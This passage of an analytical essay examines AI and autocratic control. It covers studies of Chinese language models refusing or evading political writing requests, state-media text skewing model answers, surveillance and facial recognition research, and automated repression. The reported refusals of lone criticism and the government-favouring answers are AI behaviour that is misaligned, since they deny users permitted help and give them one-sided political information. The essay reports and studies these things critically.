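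The 62-point gap between places was also measured with requests in English, though most people in China would ask in Chinese. With requests in Chinese, the gap shrank to about 18 points, while the effect of organising stayed at nearly 30. Part of the drop came from counting only open refusals, which makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. Hedged or evasive replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, against 2 per cent in English, and counting them as failures to help widens the gap between places to 32 points.

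A broader comparison of Chinese and American developers was inconclusive. It used 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 requests for comparably harmful help unrelated to politics. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 per cent, a gap of 24.1 points. On the other requests the gap was 5.7 points. The 18.4-point difference between the gaps could mean that Chinese models are especially strict about politics.

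The difference between the Chinese and American models is not statistically significant (p = 0.243). Randomly shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models. The design also cannot show that regulation caused any of these results, because the companies also differ in training text, engineering and their own choices about safety.

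### Criticism that the models can recognise

Refusing to help people who wanted to write alone is harder to explain as a defence against crowds. These people typically requested a newspaper opinion piece that weighed the evidence and answered opposing arguments fairly. The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of such requests when the piece opposed the government.

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes refused political requests that they could recognise as involving no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95 per cent of the lone criticism as involving no mobilisation. Yet they refused to help with about a fifth of all the political requests they had labelled that way. That figure is provisional because it matches labels given in Chinese with refusals in English. A more capable model will not make censorship more selective unless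 the company behind it wants that, and a company that fears punishment for leniency has little reason to.

Doubao, by contrast, declined even to classify requests to organise politically in China in 61 of 72 trials, although it classified every one of the matching non-political requests. This is close to the problem Margaret Roberts raised, that a model trained to avoid politics may be useless for monitoring it. But Doubao refused almost exclusively when shown calls to organise in China, so a censor could use the refusals themselves to flag those calls.

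A ruler loses useful information when AI assistants refuse to help people write criticism, but not when they refuse to help people organise. A censor who leaves up a complaint about a corrupt mayor lets the central government learn about the mayor. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's refusal to help write the complaint still restricts speech but prevents the government from getting this information. They may overstate the loss, because the request still reaches the company that runs the model, and a government could ask for a record of what people had wanted to write. But that record would contain one-line requests instead of the evidence and argument of finished articles, and people who expect a refusal will stop asking.

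### State media in the training text

Assistants can also favour a government without refusing anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* study behind the earlier figures on memorised phrases, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how state media gets into the models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI, for long passages that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64 per cent but about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of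 the material.

Researchers trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese documents to find out whether scripted articles change a model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed its description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

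Commercial models behave as though state media in their training data had influenced them too. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about China, one originally in Chinese and one in English, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. Across 37 other countries with a language largely their own, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Each result has other possible explanations, and nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model without state media to see what changes. The open-model experiment at least shows that state media in training data can have this effect.

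So a Chinese user who reaches a foreign assistant may still encounter some of her own government's opinions, with no sign of where they came from. This is propaganda more than silencing because, in Kuran's terms, it influences what people privately want. When an assistant refuses to help a worker with a petition, he is still as angry as before but a little less able to show it.

### How many people it reaches

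How much this matters depends on how much people rely on assistants. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than half the population used generative AI by the end of June 2026, and that 76 per cent of users asked it questions. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) adds that 37.6 per cent used it for text, which would be more than 260 million people. Both outlets are state media reporting the work of an official body, and neither gives the share of users who ask about politics, which may well be tiny.

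The effect of a refusal also depends on whether people can use another assistant. Assistants in freer countries refuse some requests too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates of 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 on social issues, but an American who is refused can try a rival company's assistant. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. China Daily (2025) cites a survey in which over 90 per cent of users named Chinese models as their first choice, though it is hard to know what they would choose if the others were easily available. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, found evidence that very few people in Xinjiang use VPNs, but could not say whether the blocks or fear were responsible.

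Users who persist after a refusal can often get the help they wanted, so refusals mainly deter people who were only mildly interested. People also organised strikes and petitions long before they had AI assistants, and they can write "Come to the square at eight" without one. For now, refusals probably do more to keep people from learning about past protests than to keep them from starting new ones. That could change if people lose the habit of writing unaided, or if the assistant is built into the keyboard, where the North Korean phone already replaces words.

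The toy model of a censor gives a rough idea of what refusals could add even then. It assumed that 5 per cent of people protest whatever anyone else does. A generous assumption for the ruler is that refusals make half of them wait for others to protest first, like everybody else. If a censor that was hiding 90 per cent of protest then fails, half the population is protesting after 27 rounds instead of 13. Officials would have about twice as long to repair the censor, but if they never managed it, everyone would still end up protesting.

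## What rulers cannot learn from a silent public

People who are afraid to criticise a ruler are usually also afraid to withhold praise, so their praise is poor evidence that they support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator can punish disloyalty, but the more people fear him, the less he learns from hearing that they are loyal. The problem is worst with generals and ministers, who have the best chance of removing him and the most reason to hide any wish to do so.

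Suppose that 40 per cent of a population supports the ruler and says so. Of the rest, a share f is too frightened to admit to opposing him and claims to support him too. The chance that someone who professes loyalty is really loyal is then

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6f).

Suppose 40 per cent of people support a ruler and all of them say so when asked. If one in ten opponents is frightened enough to profess loyalty too, someone who professes loyalty has an 87 per cent chance of being a supporter, so the answer is good evidence. If half of the opponents are that frightened, the chance falls to 57 per cent. If all of them are, it is 40 per cent, the same as for someone picked at random, and the ruler has learned nothing by asking. He would hear the same unanimous answer if only 5 per cent of people supported him.

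Frightened people also keep quiet about problems that have little to do with loyalty, such as a mayor who steals or a factory that makes defective tractors. A ruler can then keep making a mistake for years because nobody who suffers from it dares to mention it.

### The harvest of 1958

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials were under heavy pressure to report record harvests, and those who reported ordinary ones risked a charge of "rightism". Some moved rice plants from several fields into one so that visitors would see a miraculous crop. Officials at each level of the hierarchy often raised the figures before passing them up to the next. The government announced a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes for the year, but later official statistics show about 200 million.

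The false figures caused harm because the state based its grain purchases on what officials had reported. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes, needs 65 to last until the next harvest, and must sell 30 per cent of its reported crop to the state. If the village head reports honestly, the village keeps 70 tonnes. If he reports 200, the state takes 60 and the villagers have 40 to live on, and he can't correct the figure without confessing that he lied.

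China's leaders thought they had more grain than the country could eat. They moved farm workers into steelmaking, let communal canteens serve free meals, and cut the area sown with grain. The harvest of 1959 fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took more of it than it had the year before.

Some of the truth did reach Mao. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him, and the purge that followed deterred other officials from doing the same. Mao had also accepted the claim that peasants were hiding grain, which explained the shortages without blaming his policy. Officials who believed this, or pretended to, searched villages for food that did not exist. Most estimates of the famine's death toll lie between 15 and 45 million.

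False reports were not the only cause of the famine, and historians disagree about how much Mao knew and when. Better measurement might have exposed the invented harvests, but it is less clear how it would have helped Peng. The Communist Party survived the famine, and Mao led it until he died in 1976. A government can therefore be disastrously ignorant and still last, at least if its victims are scattered across the countryside and cannot act together.

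### Why a ruler might allow some criticism

Free newspapers could have exposed the false harvests, but they would also have let each hungry village learn about the others. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) models this tradeoff mathematically. Reporters can help a central government control local officials, who behave better when they fear exposure. But if the reports reveal that discontent is widespread, people may rise up together. Lorentzen found that under some conditions the regime does best to permit investigative reporting on lower-level officials and adjust the amount to the level of social tension.

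Made-up numbers illustrate why adjusting the amount of censorship might work. Suppose a country has 100 counties. Ten have a corruption scandal in a calm year, and 40 do in a bad year. People will rise up if they are sure it is a bad year. If newspapers print every scandal, readers can tell by counting. So the censor lets them print all ten in a calm year and ten of the 40 in a bad one. Readers see ten scandals either way, so even someone who knows the rule can't tell which kind of year it is. A corrupt official is certain to be exposed in a calm year and has a one in four chance of being exposed in a bad one. The ruler gets much of the benefit of a free press, though the press restrains officials least when corruption is most widespread.

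Lorentzen also found that a regime may allow less press freedom when more information circulates outside its control. In the example, if people already hear about six scandals through gossip, newspapers can print only four more without taking the total past ten. A new technology that helps people talk to one another could therefore lead the regime to restrict the official press further.

This may be one reason Chinese censors once left up so many complaints about corrupt officials. But a complaint is useful to the ruler only if it reaches someone with the power and the wish to act. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) identifies the officials in between as the obstacle. It draws on internal messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and the higher officials it reported to, and finds that corruption complaints citizens had posted online could be missing from the agency's reports.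 A ruler who adjusts control of the press to the level of tension also needs a way to measure that tension, most obviously surveillance.

### What the Stasi knew

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, made the best-documented attempt to learn through surveillance what people would not say openly. By the usual figures, in 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. They opened letters, tapped telephones and reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes spouses.

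The Stasi learned a great deal this way. In June 1989 its analysts counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and identified about 60 people as the hard core. In September, as thousands left the country, they gave the Party leadership a list of reasons, including shortages of goods, poor services, restrictions on travel and the behaviour of officials. The list was sensible and much like one a Western journalist might have written.

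The Stasi was much less successful at predicting what would happen. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his senior officers whether there was about to be another 17 June, the date of the 1953 uprising. One assured him there would not be, because the Stasi existed to prevent it. Less than six weeks later, 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. That was 28 times the number of activists the Stasi had counted in the whole country, so nearly all the marchers must have been people it had no particular reason to watch. For the reasons Kuran gives, many of them probably could not have told an informer in August that they would march in October.

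Understanding the grievances did not help the leadership much either. Letting people travel would have removed one of the main complaints, but it would also have let them leave for good, which the state had built the Berlin Wall to prevent. Erich Honecker, who led the Party until October 1989, later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could find the same things in the Western media. A ruler who has accurate information can still decline to believe it or find no remedy he can accept.

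Surveillance on this scale also did lasting harm. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. Some Stasi district offices recruited more heavily than others, so otherwise similar counties had different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more often unemployed. The comparison assumes that nothing else important changed at the district borders, which is plausible but hard to prove.

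Digital surveillance might do less of this damage. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different descriptions of state surveillance. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine their trust in one another. That makes sense, because a camera gives nobody a reason to suspect a friend. But the experiment measured students' reactions to a description, whereas the damage in East Germany built up over decades.

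### From welfare to arrests

People who won't say what they think still travel, make phone calls, spend money and meet their friends, and software can record all of it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argued that a ruler uses these records to make more arrests, and spends less on keeping everyone else content.

In this argument, a ruler's opponents are either radicals, who are likely to organise protests and expensive to win over, or moderates, who are more numerous and cheaper to satisfy. Suppose a town has ten radicals, each arrest costs the ruler 2 units, and a clinic that would keep the moderates from protesting costs 100. If the police have so little information that only one arrest in a hundred catches a radical, they must make about 1,000 arrests to find all ten. That would cost 2,000, so the ruler builds the clinic instead. If surveillance raises the success rate to one in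 two, the police need only 20 arrests, which cost 40, and the ruler may decide not to build the clinic.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced at different times in different places. The first phase, completed in 2005, consisted mainly of population databases, internet monitoring, and identity checks at places such as hotels and railway stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

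About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, finished this phase by 2005, and 280 finished later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Counties with a finished system spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than the comparison predicted. A second method, which allows for the possibility that earlier spending influenced where the system was finished first, gave 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew less in counties with a finished system than in the others.

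The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and urban districts had received by 2012. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13, so Xu describes the number as almost doubling. These figures cover only the cases that human rights groups recorded, and such groups probably miss many.

By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide from the cameras. A ruler could not tell from the same data which explanation is right, though it would matter a great deal to him.

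The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. The budget data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Xu argues that counties did not simply move money from welfare to the police, because the cuts, relative to other counties, were about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending. But that figure includes a fall in education spending that could easily be due to chance, and without it the difference is about 40 per cent. Xu also finds that pilot counties produced less grain and cotton than expected, and treats this as a sign of lower public spending on farming. City cameras seem unlikely to have reduced cotton production. Pilot counties may have been losing farmland to building faster than the others, though Xu adjusts for land area, population and industrial output.

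If Xu is right, the ruler's ignorance had protected people. He had to keep the whole town reasonably content because he did not know which few residents would cause trouble. Losing the clinic might also make silence less stable. The moderates now have a new grievance and stay quiet only because nobody is left to organise them. If the surveillance failed for long enough, a new organiser would find more people willing to listen.

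### Facial recognition and the weather

Counting arrests does not show whether surveillance prevents protests. Comparing places with more and less surveillance can also mislead, because police buy the equipment where they expect trouble, so the places with the most may also have the most protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues avoided this problem when studying facial recognition in China.

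They first confirmed that unrest leads to purchases of facial-recognition AI. They took 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials were mainly reacting to it.

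To find out whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Storms and heavy rain affect whether people turn out on a given day, and officials cannot choose them. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measurements, from thunder to visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the adjustments for place, time and local economy, their main result is approximately

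unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A),

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is how much facial-recognition AI the security agencies have accumulated. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI (A = 0), a one-unit rise in W increases unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture one standard deviation above average (A = 1), it increases unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. When the researchers measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect.

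A rich or well-run prefecture might buy more AI and also have fewer protests for other reasons. Beraja and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, and found no significant effect. Past unrest did not change the influence of the weather either, so the results are less likely to reflect only a history of unrest.

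These checks are reassuring, but the main estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version it just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, though it reaches it when the researchers adjust for population. The margin of error is also wide enough to include an effect as small as the one they found for schools and hospitals. The researchers also counted contracts without knowing how well the police used what they bought. A contract in Heilongjiang province that required a system covering at least 30 million people counts the same as a contract for a single town.

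The police seem to have expected the technology to work, because they changed their staffing. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. Companies that won a security contract after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, and their chance of starting to export tripled. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime and the industry strengthen each other. Beraja says in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the results suggest the technology is effective in "chilling unrest", but he and his colleagues caution in the paper that China's political stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

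A newer study with different data supports the finding about cameras. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, uses 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in Chinese cities and compares their locations with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. In the most heavily watched places, cameras alone reduced protests within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved just outside that range. The city-wide result is a correlation, and the cities that bought facial recognition may have differed in other ways.

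Unrest in *AI-tocracy* includes protests, demands such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats of action such as a boycott. In the average prefecture, only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. AI appeared to weaken the effect of the weather on all three kinds of unrest. A ruler who buys facial recognition to prevent protests may therefore also be stopping people from telling him what they want.

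### When the data agree with the ruler

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that automation could make it even harder for autocrats to learn how their policies are working. They treat a political system as a feedback loop in which a government tries a policy, sees how it worked, and adjusts. Democracies get this feedback from elections, newspapers and opponents who point out mistakes. An autocrat who has suppressed these may hope that machine learning will replace them. But his beliefs influence what the software looks for and what counts as success, so its output tends to confirm what he already thought.

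Suppose a city has two districts, each with 100 secret opponents of the government. The police distrust the northern district and station 60 per cent of their officers there. They arrest 60 people in the north and 40 in the south. Software trained on these arrests predicts that 60 per cent of future arrests will be in the north, and the police assign their officers accordingly. The next year's arrests again split 60 to 40. The software appears to be perfectly accurate, and nobody finds out that the two districts have the same number of opponents.

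A ruler could break this loop by sending some officers to districts chosen at random and comparing the results. Democracies make the same error with ordinary crime, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge, but there the people under suspicion can complain, and sometimes win. In an autocracy, somebody inside the government has to suspect the software and be willing to say so. The essay contains no measurements of how often rulers are misled in this way, and it predates the general use of chatbots.

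Officials can corrupt data before any software processes it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting infectious diseases, so that news of an outbreak would reach Beijing quickly. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system, and for a time they insisted there were no new cases. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and some of those villagers had become poor again.

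Officials sometimes falsify the machine's output as well. In 2022, depositors at several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and some planned to travel there to protest. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who consulted the health-code data would have mistaken people who wanted their money back for people who posed a risk of infection.

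### Knowing who and knowing why

Machines are best at identifying people the state already suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish this from finding unknown threats among millions of ordinary citizens, where threats are so rare that most alarms are false. The Golden Shield's ticket alerts were an example of the easier task, since somebody had already put the petitioner's name on a list. People still do much of the work of making such lists. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about his book *The Sentinel State*, argues that China's political control depends more on human surveillance networks than on facial recognition.

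Identifying individuals also matters less when a grievance is widespread. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. The cameras did not prevent later protests over the collapse of the currency from spreading to all 31 provinces. The government could tell without software that people were angry about the currency, and to end the protests it needed either a way to stop the currency from falling or soldiers willing to shoot protesters.

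Behaviour is also less reliable evidence than it looks, because people who know that a machine is watching may put on an act. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday matters, because they monitor themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk. If so, a ruler learns little from people's behaviour while they are nervous and obedient, and learns more as they relax and his control over them weakens.

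Machines can still help a ruler find out which policies are failing. A ruler can use satellite images to estimate a harvest without relying on a village head. A language model could summarize millions of complaints for the capital, bypassing officials like those Pan and Chen studied. Local officials would then have a stronger reason to stop people from complaining, but that is harder than leaving complaints out of a report.

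A ruler can detect a problem more easily than explain it. Payment records might show that a town has stopped buying meat, but the reason could be high prices, unpaid wages, a rumour about disease or a boycott. Each calls for a different response, since lowering the price of meat will not help workers who have not been paid. The ruler could ask people for the reason, but they would have to believe it was safe to answer.

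Timing may matter as much as accuracy. In the autumn of 1958, satellite images could have shown Mao that reports of a nearly doubled harvest were false, when he could still have reduced the state's grain purchases and blamed a few boastful officials. By the following summer he had staked his authority on the campaign, and he dismissed the minister who told him it was going wrong. Automated measurement would probably help most early, before the ruler has committed himself in public and while the people who run the system still dare to show him its findings.

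## Replacing the people who carry out repression

A ruler who knows whom to arrest still needs someone to make the arrest. Étienne de La Boétie, a young French law student, based his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* on this fact in about 1550. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and borrows the rest from the people he oppresses. Those people could therefore bring him down without a fight by refusing to serve him. La Boétie explained that they rarely do because five or six men grow rich by serving the tyrant, six hundred live off those few, and six thousand live off the six hundred.

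The philosopher David Hume gave a narrower version in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He thought a despot might drive his ordinary subjects like cattle but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". On this view, a ruler needs only the consent of the people with the weapons. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the argument into a strategy in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation, some meant to make police, soldiers and officials stop doing their jobs.

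The political theorist Hannah Arendt asked what would happen if a ruler no longer needed guards. She distinguished power, which people have when they act together and which depends on numbers, from violence, which depends on weapons. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she pointed out that governments have always been far better armed than their subjects, so better weapons do little to prevent revolutions. The government's advantage lasts only while soldiers obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in Hungary in 1956. She allowed one exception for robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She kept this exception when she expanded the essay into her book *On Violence* (1970).

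Arendt cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That has not happened more than half a century later, but her exception no longer sounds like science fiction. Roger Berkowitz, writing about drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), notes that a tyrant with robots would still need people to build, program and maintain them. He doubts this would restrain the tyrant much, because an electrician can justify his job to himself more easily than a man who arrests and kills dissenters can.

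The push button also has the more basic limitation that it destroys people, whom a ruler generally wants to work. Arendt believed that Soviet officials gave up Stalin's methods because they saw that more terror would paralyse the country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could eventually remove this restraint too. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, the state could tax the machines and neglect the people, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore their taxpayers. That would take a far greater change than automating the police, so for now a ruler with robot soldiers would still need people to work.

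### Three decisions in 1989

Three communist governments faced huge crowds in 1989, and their security forces behaved differently in each.

In Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and members of the workers' militia, and the hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen stayed away. Six prominent local people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three Party secretaries, issued an appeal for calm that loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the district Party, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back. Hackenberg had received no answer and the crowd was much larger than anyone had planned for, so he told the forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called to agree when the march was nearly over.

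Most of the forces in Leipzig never had to choose whether to shoot, because nobody gave them the order. Robots would have waited for the same telephone call. They might still have changed the outcome indirectly, since an official who is certain his forces will obey has one less reason to hesitate before giving the order.

In Beijing the leadership did give the order. In May, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The first troops to approach the city met crowds that blocked their trucks, and they withdrew without shooting. The leadership then spent two weeks bringing in units from many parts of China. On the night of 3 June these troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many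 more. The 38th, under other officers, played a prominent part. Xu's refusal delayed the crackdown, but the government could replace him.

Romania's army obeyed at first and then changed sides. Soldiers and secret police killed protesters in the city of Timișoara on 17 December, and in Bucharest on the night of the 21st. The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. The government called him a traitor who had killed himself, but many soldiers believed that Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator, had ordered him shot for refusing to attack the crowds. Milea's successor, Victor Stănculescu, sent the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter within hours, soldiers captured him, and a firing squad executed him on Christmas Day.

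An obedient machine army would have helped Ceaușescu most. It would have spared China's leaders two anxious weeks, but how much it would have helped East Germany's leaders is unclear. These cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how much soldiers' loyalty usually matters.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected, and large campaigns were more likely to cause defections. A large peaceful crowd probably includes relatives or acquaintances of some of the soldiers, and soldiers who do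 not fear for their lives have less reason to shoot.

Part of the relationship between desertion and a government's fall must run the other way, because soldiers also desert governments they expect to lose. Nor does a government's reliance on human soldiers guarantee that a revolution will succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of the nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. This decline in the success rate came before machines could replace soldiers, so rulers had evidently found other ways to keep their soldiers from deserting.

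### A guard strong enough to take over

Guards can overthrow a ruler as well as disobey him, and most dictators who lose office unconstitutionally lose it to coups. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The usual conclusion is that a ruler who faces a serious enemy has to build a strong army and accept a greater risk of a coup.

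McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, found a flaw in this reasoning. A general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. Their model gives the army a strength s, which is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's personal guards have a strength of 1, and the outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, has a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the present ruler is worth b, and defeat by anybody is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

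b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

Suppose s is 3, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. If the threat also has a strength of 3, loyalty is worth 0.2 to the general and a coup is worth 0.275, so he attempts one. If the threat has a strength of 9, loyalty is worth 0.1 and a coup about 0.09. He stays loyal because he would probably soon lose the prize.

In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat never suffers a coup. He picks the most competent general and, if necessary, limits his resources, even if this leaves the army too weak to defeat its enemies. Coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a big threat equips a big army, and the general, who can see that the threat is small, turns the army on him. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups were less likely during wars and crises, which is consistent with danger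 keeping generals loyal.

Automation could change several quantities in this model, and not all in the ruler's favour. The cost of a coup, c, comes partly from the difficulty of conspiring. Plotters have to recruit other officers in secret, trust them not to inform, and make sure that units outside the plot stay in their barracks. A commander whose machines obey his codes can skip most of this. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.02 in the example, a coup under the stronger threat is worth about 0.17 to him, while loyalty is still worth only 0.1. The threat would have to reach a strength of about 50 before he preferred to stay loyal.

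But a ruler with software that could plan and run military operations might not need a general at all. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler hires a general only if the general is more competent than the ruler. They set aside the case where no general is more competent, but such software would make it a serious possibility, because a dictator with no military talent could then command the army himself.

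A ruler with his own satellites and analysts would know about as much as his general, which would shrink the gap in knowledge that causes coups in the model. The gap could grow if the general controlled the sensors and the software that interprets their data.

The model also assumes that the general loses everything if the threat wins. This is often true of a foreign invasion, but Romania's generals let a rebellion succeed and kept their army. Officers who expect to serve the next government have little reason to die for the present one, and they can bring it down by staying in barracks. Although a machine has no career to protect after a revolution, its commander does, and he could order it not to intervene.

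### Secret police with interests of their own

Most repression happens long before anyone calls out the army. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Adam Przeworski and Tiberiu Dragu study the agencies that do this work. The ruler pays security agents to stop opposition from organising, but he can't easily check how hard they try, and he can't do without them. The agents can exploit this by using their influence over the ruler to take a larger share of the spoils of power, or by enriching themselves at other people's expense, for instance by taking bribes. Przeworski and Dragu call the first politics and the second corruption.

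In the model, a ruler is more likely to survive if his agents can profit only from politics, even though they then take from him rather than from his subjects. A plausible reason is that a police chief who lives off a share of the ruler's income loses it if the ruler falls, so he works hard to prevent that. A chief with a good income from bribes has less to lose if the ruler falls, and has other things to do with his time.

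Security chiefs can carry out repression and build their own power base at the same time. Zhou Yongkang ran China's police and courts from 2007 to 2012 and built up a large network of allies. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not form their own power bases, engage in corruption or defy authority out of conviction. If so, automation should suit rulers very well in Dragu and Przeworski's terms, because it removes the more damaging temptation. The people who work with the software can still be corrupted, though. In 2012 Chinese police arrested employees of the search company Baidu on suspicion of deleting posts for money. Automation may leave fewer people to bribe, but each of them can do more for the money than a patrolman who lets one smuggler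 go. A corrupt engineer could remove a whole list of names from the system.

### Twenty units and twenty copies

Human soldiers and copies of a machine also fail in different patterns. Suppose a ruler sends 20 human units against a crowd, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing to shoot. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. Now suppose he sends 20 machine units that run the same software, with a 5 per cent chance that a software fault disables them all that day. There is a 95 per cent chance that all 20 obey and a 5 per cent chance that none do. In both cases, an average of one unit in 20 fails.

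Which force is better depends on how many failures the ruler can tolerate.

| | Chance that all 20 obey | Chance that more than five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent human units | 36% | about 0.03% |
| Copies of one system | 95% | 5% |

If the ruler needs only 15 units, the human force almost never fails, while the machines fail one time in 20, so on these figures he is better off keeping the soldiers.

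But soldiers do not decide independently. They watch the same crowd and hear the same rumours, and a unit that sees another refuse may find it easier to refuse too, much like the people in Granovetter's square. If the first refusal always spread to everyone, the human force would collapse 64 per cent of the time. If a refusal has a probability p of spreading to the whole force, the chance of collapse is roughly 0.64p. This exceeds the machines' 5 per cent once p is above about 8 per cent, so even a small chance of refusal spreading is enough for a ruler to gain from replacing his soldiers.

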